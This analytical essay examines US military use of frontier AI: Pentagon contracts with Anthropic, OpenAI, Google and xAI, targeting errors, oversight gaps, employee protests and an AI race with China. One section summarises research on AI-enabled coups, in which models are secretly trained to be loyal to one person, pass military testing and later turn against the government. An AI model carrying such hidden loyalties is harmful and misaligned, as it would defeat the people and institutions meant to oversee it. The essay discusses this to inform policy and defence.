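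A developer also has an interest in judging its own product favorably. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She was discussing contracts under which AI companies forecast risks for the Pentagon, and she called it a "subversion of democratic processes" when companies become the arbiters of life-and-death risks. Her point also applies when a company claims that its model is fit for nearly everything the military wants, because that claim helps sell the model. Anthropic's two refusals are easier to believe because they put its military business at risk.

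Anthropic's power over policy is at least narrow. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the company's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. He later told Bloomberg that Anthropic would not withhold its technology from a particular operation even if he privately thought the operation was a bad idea.

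Both companies say that elected officials should eventually settle these questions. Amodei said that a standing argument between a company and the Pentagon was untenable in the long term and that Congress should act. Kent replied that Congress might never catch up with such a fast-moving technology. Amodei thought Congress needed to catch up "only once", because the issues are few. That seems optimistic, because his essay had already raised propaganda and strategic decision-making as further problems.

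OpenAI says that companies should help inform decisions about AI in government, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The word "alone" still allows companies a share in those decisions. OpenAI's principles let it choose which governments to work with, and suspend or end a partnership if the partner's conduct departs too far from OpenAI's values. It claims much the same right to refuse as Anthropic does, but in more modest language.

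The objection would be very strong if a company tried to override a law Congress had passed on one of these uses. Until Congress acts, the alternative to a company's limit is often a rule the Pentagon writes for itself. The six Democratic senators who wrote to AI companies in March accepted company safeguards as a stopgap.

### Limits a company cannot check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was investigating and had not publicly claimed responsibility. US Central Command, which was using Claude and other AI tools in the Maven Smart System to help generate possible targets, hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

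In the original interview, Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Emily Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used the models. He then said that a human had made the final call, "not Claude", and repeated that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He may be right that a human made the final call, but he was inferring it from how the military generally uses Claude, since by his own account he did not know what had happened in this case.

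Amodei also said that this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's limits. Their wording allows Claude to help identify a target as long as a person decides whether to attack it, so the limit depends on how much thought that person gives the decision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Bloomberg that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven and supports military AI, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. Anthropic cannot see whether either is happening.

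One reply is that a company can build its limits into the model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic restricted the two uses through safeguards in Claude as well as its contract. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) said that it also builds principles such as human rights and human control into its models' behaviour. A model can refuse a request on a classified network even if no company employee is watching. But it has only the information its users give it. An analyst who asks it to match two lists of phone numbers does not have to say whose numbers they are, and an agency could divide a surveillance programme into thousands of such harmless-looking requests.

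The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence that written limits matter. Its officials would have had little reason to fight over two clauses they expected to ignore, although they may have objected to the principle that a supplier can set terms. The evidence is weaker because the Pentagon then signed with OpenAI, which announced similar limits. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem. If OpenAI's limits are as binding as Anthropic's, it is hard to see why the Pentagon accepted them after punishing Anthropic.

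OpenAI argues that the government's overseers should do the checking. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, says that the company does not oversee the government and should not. OpenAI offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits, and trials of tools that would let authorised reviewers examine an AI system's inputs and outputs before a decision. Its July principles also say that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use.

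Oversight by an inspector general or a congressional committee is a better answer than asking the public to trust the company, because these overseers can have the security clearance and legal authority that the company lacks. It works only if they are independent of the people they check. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

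## The case against military involvement

Critics of military involvement doubt that limits written by companies, or checks by overseers a president can dismiss, will be enough. They want the armed forces kept further away from frontier AI. They argue that secrecy hides mistakes from outsiders and that models that make things up are helping to choose targets. They also argue that treating AI as a weapon turns a danger every country shares into a contest, and that a few officials who controlled very capable AI could use it to seize power.

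The worries about secrecy and errors apply to models that soldiers use now, while those about a race and a coup depend on AI much more capable than today's and apply mainly to a military that directs development.

### What outsiders cannot see

The argument about secrecy depends on three assumptions: people outside a project often find faults that its builders miss or prefer to ignore, military classification shuts those people out, and nobody inside fully replaces them. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI has two layers of secrecy, because companies hide how they build the models and the armed forces hide how they use them.

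Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not agreed on a threshold for acceptable risk from AI, which leaves AI companies to choose it themselves. They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and that the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and he published that figure, so anyone could dispute it.

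Under its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon asks the companies to forecast risks from their own products, on the grounds that frontier laboratories are unusually good at it. Khlaaf told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have been supported by little evidence and emphasise risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Military officials who believe such a forecast have a reason to buy more from the company that made it.

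Outsiders have trouble establishing even what the contracts contain. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract includes it. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them because the government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the later agreement for classified networks.

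Secret military work on AI can get some scrutiny, but inspectors cannot review uses of AI that nobody recorded. Supporters of military involvement can point out that inspectors with clearances can read redacted pages, that government laboratories can run classified tests a company could not run alone, and that AI companies keep plenty of secrets without military involvement. The records inspectors need may not exist, however. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. When Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, and The Independent asked about the case, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped in specific strikes.

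### Errors in the kill chain

The Pentagon has used machine vision for targeting since 2021 and more recently, in Iran, also used language models to identify and rank targets, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). Opinio Juris argues that the military has adopted these models much faster than anyone can test them for use in real conditions.

The case against using AI models to advise on military decisions rests on three premises: that the models often make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, that war produces many such situations, and that the people who review the models' suggestions will not catch enough of the mistakes. Most defenders of military AI accept the first two but say that a human makes the final decision.

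Khlaaf thinks this defence fails. Anthropic allows its models to recommend targets but refuses their use in fully autonomous weapons. She considers this difference superficial in practice because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. She argues that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets.

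In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview about her institute's work with Airwars, Khlaaf gave an example from Gaza. The Israeli military was using a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and the model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload". People were put on a target list as a result, before someone caught the error. A small mistranslation like this could kill someone, though in this case a human check worked. Khlaaf argues that such checks will fail more often when people are short of time.

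She also warns that militaries chain AI systems together, so that one system's mistake becomes the next one's input. Suppose a chain has four systems, each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no later system corrects an earlier error, the whole chain is right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), even though each system looks accurate when tested alone.

Real error rates for targeting are much harder to find. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that baseline accuracy is 30 to 60%, but she did not say for which models or tasks. War on the Rocks cites a test called HalluLens, on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. A safety system can fail up to 10% of the times it is needed and still meet the lowest grade on an engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, while the highest grade allows at most 0.01%. The comparison shows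 how far a general-purpose model can be from the reliability that engineers expect of a system such as an emergency shutdown. It is only suggestive, because answering a factual question is a different task from summarising a report that an analyst has supplied.

Khlaaf goes too far, though, in extending conclusions about autonomous weapons to systems that only recommend targets. A screening test that wrongly flags many healthy patients is still useful if doctors take the time to do an independent biopsy before they operate. The value of targeting recommendations therefore depends on how often reviewers reject the bad ones. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior official who had worked on AI for combat told the outlet that commanders run out of prepared targets about two weeks into a war and start demanding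 new ones. Reviewers would then be under the most pressure just as the targets became less familiar.

The best reply is that armed forces have more experience with dangerous technology than any AI company, and have safety systems with no equivalent at companies that release a new model every few months. In 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, which requires documentary proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet its standards. The Navy has lost one submarine since then, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which had never received full SUBSAFE certification. The Pentagon also has a general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers rank each hazard by severity and probability and an official must formally accept any remaining risk.

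Khlaaf and Myers West largely agree with this. They want the armed forces to hold AI to these older standards and blame AI companies for replacing them with vaguer ones. In ordinary engineering, for example, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and environment. They say AI developers have borrowed the term for general claims that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Their criticism therefore supports stricter military standards as much as it supports keeping the military out.

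It is doubtful whether the old testing methods can cope with the new models. An aviation regulator certifies a particular design for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no single use and changes with each update. War on the Rocks argues that this makes obsolete the Pentagon's practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely. Hegseth's order to put new models on military networks within 30 days of release leaves little time to repeat the tests. The military's experience is a good reply to these concerns only if the Pentagon lets its safety engineers delay a deployment. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, thinks armed forces should use AI while dealing with its limitations and risks, which requires giving someone that power.

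### The employee protests of 2026

Many people who build these models objected to the Pentagon's terms in early 2026. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. They wanted Google to forbid using Gemini for surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons without human oversight. A separate letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", went to the leaders of Google and OpenAI. It had just over 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

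Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, and employees of rival companies signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. On 6 March protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the US Capitol. Sam Altman apologised for the Pentagon deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google's staff had less success, although a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that their spring letter against the classified deal had grown to around a thousand signatures.

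The joint letter and the one to Dean asked for roughly the limits that Anthropic had set, but did not ask the companies to stop working with the military. They are therefore better evidence of unease about unrestricted use than of support for leaving defence work. The DeepMind researcher's complaints were more fundamental. He said that Google had not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that many staff still did not know about the deal because management had never clearly told them. People who know a model's weaknesses cannot warn its users if they do not know who those users are.

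When people call on AI companies to refuse military work, the usual reply is that another supplier will take it on looser terms. That is more or less what happened after Anthropic refused. OpenAI signed a contract, and then Google signed one that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the comparison may be unfair to Google.

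"We Will Not Be Divided" seems to respond to this problem by asking the signers' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". OpenAI signed its classified deal on the day Axios reported the letter. Even a united refusal would have had limits, because the Pentagon could have turned to open-weight models, which might be less capable but have no supplier who can object.

Any supplier, including the worst, can argue that someone worse would otherwise do the job. That argument justifies a careful company's involvement only if the company's presence changes what the military does, for instance by keeping safeguards that a replacement would remove.

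### A contest over a shared hazard

If people lost control of an AI more capable than any army, it would endanger the country that built it as well as that country's rivals. A military that treats AI as a weapon may still see a rival's progress as the greater danger. It would then assign researchers to make its AI stronger instead of studying how to control it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions made by people who want to race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are reasons not to race. One is that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that ASI is near or that it would escape control.

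The first danger in this argument is war. An AI that gave a decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage or bomb an American project before it was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the research, the American lead would shrink, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

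The second danger is losing control of the system. If it could overpower the world's strongest armies, as the racers assume, losing control of it would be catastrophic. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. Such a jump would also make losing control more likely, since methods that controlled last month's system might not work on this month's. The third danger is that whoever controlled the winning system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

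Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

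Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. On these payoffs, a fairly weak inspection system would give the two sides enough trust to hold back.

But that result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. Aschenbrenner would presumably put it far above 2, since he thinks a well-run American project could control superintelligence and use it to protect democracies. If racing alone were worth 9, the required probability would rise to one half. If it were worth more than 10, a country would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore persuasive to people who think control would be hard, but much less so to those who expect a careful winner to keep it.

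In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply similar reasoning to current policy. They add that governments cannot count AI systems as they count missiles or measure their abilities well, so each side could enter a crisis expecting to win. They acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but reply that a government that merely feared a first strike might still be quick to attack. Like Chan, they doubt that China is set on such a race yet. If they are right, an American crash programme would be more likely to start a race than to win one.

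Chinese officials have warned about some of the same dangers. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations, the Chinese government said that weapons must stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also called on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA scholars who wrote about AGI in PLA Daily in 2025, also feared that humans might fail to control it. Their article is stronger evidence of concern inside the military than the position paper, because diplomats have an obvious interest in asking a stronger rival to restrain itself. China has also used a very narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban. One of the five features it listed in 2018 was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and few armies would want such a weapon.

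In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little of either side and included no inspections, but it shows that the two countries can agree on some limits on military AI despite their rivalry.

The strongest objection to the case against military involvement is that commercial competition already drives the race. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI would still compete with one another if the Pentagon cancelled every contract. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would differ from civilian AI work and need enormous data centres. But companies now build enormous data centres for commercial models, so inspectors would have to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one in the same kind of data centre.

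Military involvement could make the AI race harder to stop. A legislature can order all the companies in its country to slow down together, so that none loses ground to the others, but it has no authority over a rival country's military. Officers are also likely to oppose a slowdown at home if they depend on the companies to stay ahead of that rival.

### Seizing power with fewer people

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government and ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs help from other people, who can refuse.

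Amodei and Aschenbrenner both worry that AI could remove this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the argument in detail. The argument assumes that AI will become good enough to replace most of the soldiers, officials and analysts a coup needs, and that the people who control the AI will be able to make it obey them.

They describe three ways such a coup could happen. In the most open one, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, perhaps on the pretext that machines in a chain of command should follow orders. When he later gives an unlawful order, nobody is left to refuse it. In another, the head of an AI project secretly trains its models to serve him. The armed forces test military robots built on those models, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and the robots later turn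 against the government. In the third, which needs no robot army at first, a few people keep exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until they are strong enough to take over.

A secret military project would make exclusive access more likely, because classification limits how many people can use the system or know what it can do. It would also put the AI close to weapons.

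Aschenbrenner argues, however, that a company's chief executive could do much the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree, since the secretly loyal models they describe could come from a private company. Keeping the armed forces out would leave that danger in place and might remove the organisation best able to stop such a person. American officers also swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. That tradition protects against coups, but only as long as officers and soldiers are the ones who carry out the orders.

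Their own proposals are mostly about dividing control. They want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, several institutions to have access to the best models, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The Pentagon already buys from several companies, which helps. But Bullock reads Google's contract as letting the customer have safeguards removed, which would weaken that division of control. Google would have to remove only safeguards that block lawful uses, but during a coup the people giving the orders would be the ones claiming that the orders were lawful.

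## How far the US military shapes frontier models

The Pentagon is mainly a buyer of frontier models. Since 2025 it has also helped companies adapt their models to military work, which makes it a co-developer of the adapted versions. The contract documents released so far do not show the Pentagon choosing what goes into a frontier model's training, although the government blacked out many of the most informative passages.

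Those documents, which The Intercept sued to obtain, run to more than 400 pages. They cover the prototype agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025, and later amendments to them.

### The 2025 agreements

Each agreement is worth up to $200 million. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) uses the same description for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably the entity through which xAI signed. Each company will "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means administration and office work. A prototype can be a trial system built around an existing model, such as a tool that sorts incoming intelligence reports, so the company does not have to train a new model.

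OpenAI signed a month before the others and described its agreement in gentler terms than the Pentagon did. It said it would help the Pentagon improve health care for military families, make sense of purchasing data and defend its networks, while the Pentagon's notice put warfighting first. Neither gave much detail about actual missions, and Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon had not specified any.

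All four agreements set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and how they expect AI to develop, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI, which is normally a job for an intelligence agency. Some of these briefings are classified.

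Test datasets could give the Pentagon influence over a model. If it gave a company a thousand questions about military supply reports, with the correct answers, engineers could test each new version of the model on them and keep the changes that raised its score. The Pentagon would then affect the model without seeing the code. The effect would be large if engineers used the test while training their main model, but small if they used it only to choose between finished models. The terms that The Intercept quotes don't show which they do.

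The threat briefings could matter too, because "development / release" covers both what a company builds and when it sells it. An officer who described a new kind of cyberattack might persuade a company to train its model against it or to delay a launch. But these clauses only permit an exchange, and don't show what anyone passed on or what a company did as a result.

Much of the rest is advice, and a good deal of it goes from the companies to the military. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, where they play through an imagined situation and discuss what they would do. The companies also forecast risks from their coming models and hold seminars, including several by Google on using AI responsibly. CDAO, the Pentagon office that signed the agreements, said it wanted to broaden the military's experience with frontier AI and to help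 the companies "understand and address critical national security needs". Such an arrangement can have at least as much effect on how officers think about AI as on the AI itself.

In the agreements, the Pentagon hoped that the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Iterative refinement means repeatedly testing a model with its users and correcting it. Read literally, the phrase refers to the frontier model itself, so the military would help shape a product that millions of civilians use. It could also refer to a separate copy that the company adapts for the Pentagon.

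The other documents mostly fit the second reading. Anthropic's announcement of the award promised "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data" and mentioned Claude Gov, models it had already custom-built for national security customers. OpenAI's contract papers list a deliverable called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept reported that a version of the papers, whose status is in dispute, describes these as models designed for national security uses. In both cases the military version has its own name and customers.

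### Adapting a model and training one

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. A developer can fine-tune a copy for one customer and leave the model it sells to everyone else unchanged.

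The agreements provide decent evidence of military involvement in fine-tuning and testing, but they could hardly have paid for pre-training. At signing, the Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 under each agreement, or 1% of the most it may spend. The total for OpenAI was still about $2.0 million when officials last updated its entry on 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal procurement record. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's $2.0 million would have covered less than 2% of that.

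A military can influence a model without funding it. Hegseth tried to do this in his January 2026 memo by making "model objectivity" a main criterion for purchases. Developers can also apply lessons from a military version to the public one. The terms quoted by The Intercept neither require nor forbid this.

Engineers could carry the same lessons back to the company. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The amendment allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI publicly described them as engineers with security clearances, backed by safety researchers who would "help improve systems over time". An engineer who spends six months at Central Command will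 learn which mistakes officers care about and may well report them to colleagues in San Francisco. The Intercept does not report how many engineers have gone or where.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon planned a standing working group with leaders of the AI companies and cloud providers to discuss topics including new AI capabilities and privacy. The group would give the military a regular way to tell developers what it wants.

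Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher who thinks the public has underestimated this collaboration, told The Intercept that engineers are "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on AI for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language supports her claim about joint work more strongly than her claim about its purposes. Intelligence analysis can include surveillance and the search for targets, but "autonomous systems" also covers unarmed machines such as supply drones.

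OpenAI runs its classified service through the cloud and says it keeps control of the safety software around the model, so officers can use the model but cannot retrain it. None of the reported terms lets the Pentagon block a release, as a supervisor could, though any NSA testing before a release would come closer to that role. The agreements also do not indicate that any officer chooses a company's research projects, the way General Groves did for the Manhattan Project.

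### From prototypes to daily use

Pentagon staff could already use commercial models in 2025 through several older systems, including an Army workspace and the Maven Smart System. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a single website meant for its whole workforce, including contractors, and Google's Gemini was the first model available on it. The Pentagon cleared the site for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5).

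In the first five months, more than 1.3 million people used the site and wrote "tens of millions of prompts", according to the Department of War's May 2026 press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Those totals imply fairly light use. If there were between 20 million and 100 million prompts, the average user wrote about 3 to 15 a month. Some people must have used it far more, but many seem to have tried it without making it part of their daily work.

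On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already had Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had planned to add Claude too, until the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon said that ChatGPT Mil, its edition of the chatbot, "brings a familiar commercial experience" into a secure setting, for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Here the Pentagon is plainly a buyer, paying for roughly what office workers elsewhere already have.

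The US military may be getting worse AI tools than the public can buy. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes an anonymous US official who said in early September that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer, using a personally paid subscription, could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the official's inability to build agents is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". The Pentagon may count simple saved assistants as agents, or some offices may have features that others lack. The complaint is more about the software around the model than the model itself. If the military directed frontier development, it would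 presumably make sure its own staff had the best tools.

That official was talking about unclassified work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explained that Claude was for some time the only model from GenAI.mil's original partners in use on classified networks, through the software company Palantir. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it looked for replacements. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover impact level 6, for classified data, and level 7, for the most sensitive systems, including top-secret ones.

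The deals were less settled than the announcement suggested. A Pentagon official conceded that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI said its listed deal was the one it had struck earlier in the year. Google had reached its agreement only that week, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies already had permission to run on classified networks.

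The Pentagon used the term loosely when it called all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". OpenAI, Google and xAI train models at or near the frontier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Nvidia is best known for its chips, and a person familiar with its deal told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement covers Nemotron, a family of models for building agents.

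Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to ask, among other things, why he had chosen it. If Pentagon money or promises of future orders helped Reflection train its first model, the military would have had more influence there than at any of the larger companies. This remains a guess because the Pentagon has not disclosed what it is paying any of the eight companies.

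In September, Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael took the Pentagon's side in the dispute, so he has an interest in saying this. But if the figure is roughly right, the military replaced a frontier model in most of its classified work in about half a year. A model designed around military needs from the beginning would be much harder to replace that quickly.

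Michael also favored having several suppliers because a single model could fall behind. He called it a mistake to have relied on one, and said the leader in AI changes every month or even every week. Here the Pentagon is a customer trying to keep up with advances that others make.

### Board members and reservists

Some of the closest ties between the Pentagon and the AI companies are personal. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he stepped down as head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. A board member can question the chief executive, see confidential plans and vote on major decisions. Nakasone also knows a great deal about foreign hackers, which is a good reason for an AI company to appoint him.

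Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board shows that the company values his knowledge and probably his contacts. It does not show that the military has a vote, because he joined as a retired officer and his duty on the board is to OpenAI. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, pointed to a possible conflict of interest because Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead, later hired OpenAI. Poulson asked the company what it had done about any conflict and got no reply. The agreement began in October 2025, about 20 months after Nakasone gave up command, and HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists it as openly competed. Poulson offers no evidence that Nakasone helped to win it.

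Cyber Command's $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI is described only as "AI platform training". Cyber Command is probably paying for lessons rather than for OpenAI to train a model, because the purchase is recorded under a code from the government's category for education services.

On 13 June 2025 the Army also swore in four current and former technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, who had previously run research at OpenAI. They were to advise the Army on technology, and the Army said it would keep them away from business involving their employers.

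Weil's commission is the most interesting of the four because he held it while in charge of products at OpenAI, a leading AI company. OpenAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon took effect three days after the ceremony. The timing shows how close the two organisations had become, but the agreement must have been in preparation well before then, and the procurement record lists it too as competed. Weil had to obey orders while on duty, but the Army had no authority over his decisions at OpenAI. If anything, the unit gave technology executives a chance to influence the Army. If one of them had changed a product because of something he learned in uniform, that would be evidence of Army influence on the companies, but it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

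Other people have moved from government to the companies. Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, leads OpenAI's national security work. When OpenAI won its prototype agreement, she told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Pentagon was also creating a framework for using the company's expertise to "develop and test solutions". Sasha Baker, who had been the Pentagon's acting policy chief, joined OpenAI to run national security policy. In 2025 Anthropic appointed Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense, to a council that advises it on government work.

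People in these jobs know how the Pentagon buys things and whom to contact there, so hiring them is good evidence that a company wants military customers, but it does little to show that the military influences research. None of these appointments put a serving officer on a team that designs training runs. Mulligan and Baker work on partnerships and policy, Shanahan is an outside adviser, and McGrew had left OpenAI before the Army commissioned him.

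### What the companies stand to gain

The 2025 agreements give the Pentagon little financial leverage over the largest developers. If OpenAI received the full $200 million evenly over two years, the $100 million a year would be at most about 0.5% of its annualized revenue, which its chief financial officer said passed $20 billion in 2025. The $2 million the Pentagon had committed by March 2026 is about 0.01% of that revenue. Anthropic was in much the same position. When it lost its agreement, Fortune (2026) reported that it was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year and that the loss was "not a huge blow".

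These percentages leave out some military income because Palantir and the cloud providers resell access to models, the classified deals have no published price, and intelligence agencies seldom disclose what they buy. The Pentagon can also choose to spend more on AI. In May 2026 it gave Scale AI, a company that prepares and sifts data, a $500 million contract, five times the size of the one it replaced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). An AI company might accept a small contract now in the hope of winning a much larger one later, as Google's cloud executives did with Project Maven.

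The companies also offer government their models free or at a discount. In August 2025 the GSA (2025), the agency that negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered free licences to federal, state, local and tribal governments and halved the price of usage. A licence normally costs $15 per user per month, so a million free ones would be worth $180 million a year, more than OpenAI could earn annually from its 2025 Pentagon agreement. Software companies often discount to win customers who will find it hard to leave, so these offers need not be a bid for political favour, but they show that the companies want something from government other than immediate revenue.

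Helping developers protect themselves from spies might give the Pentagon some influence over them. The armed forces and the NSA know things about foreign hackers that no company can find out alone, and the 2025 agreements allow the Pentagon to brief companies on threats. If a briefing stopped the theft of a model, it could be worth far more to a developer than $100 million a year. But the released terms provide only for "appropriate briefings", without further detail. Showing that security help gives the Pentagon influence would require a case in which a company changed its plans to get or keep that help.

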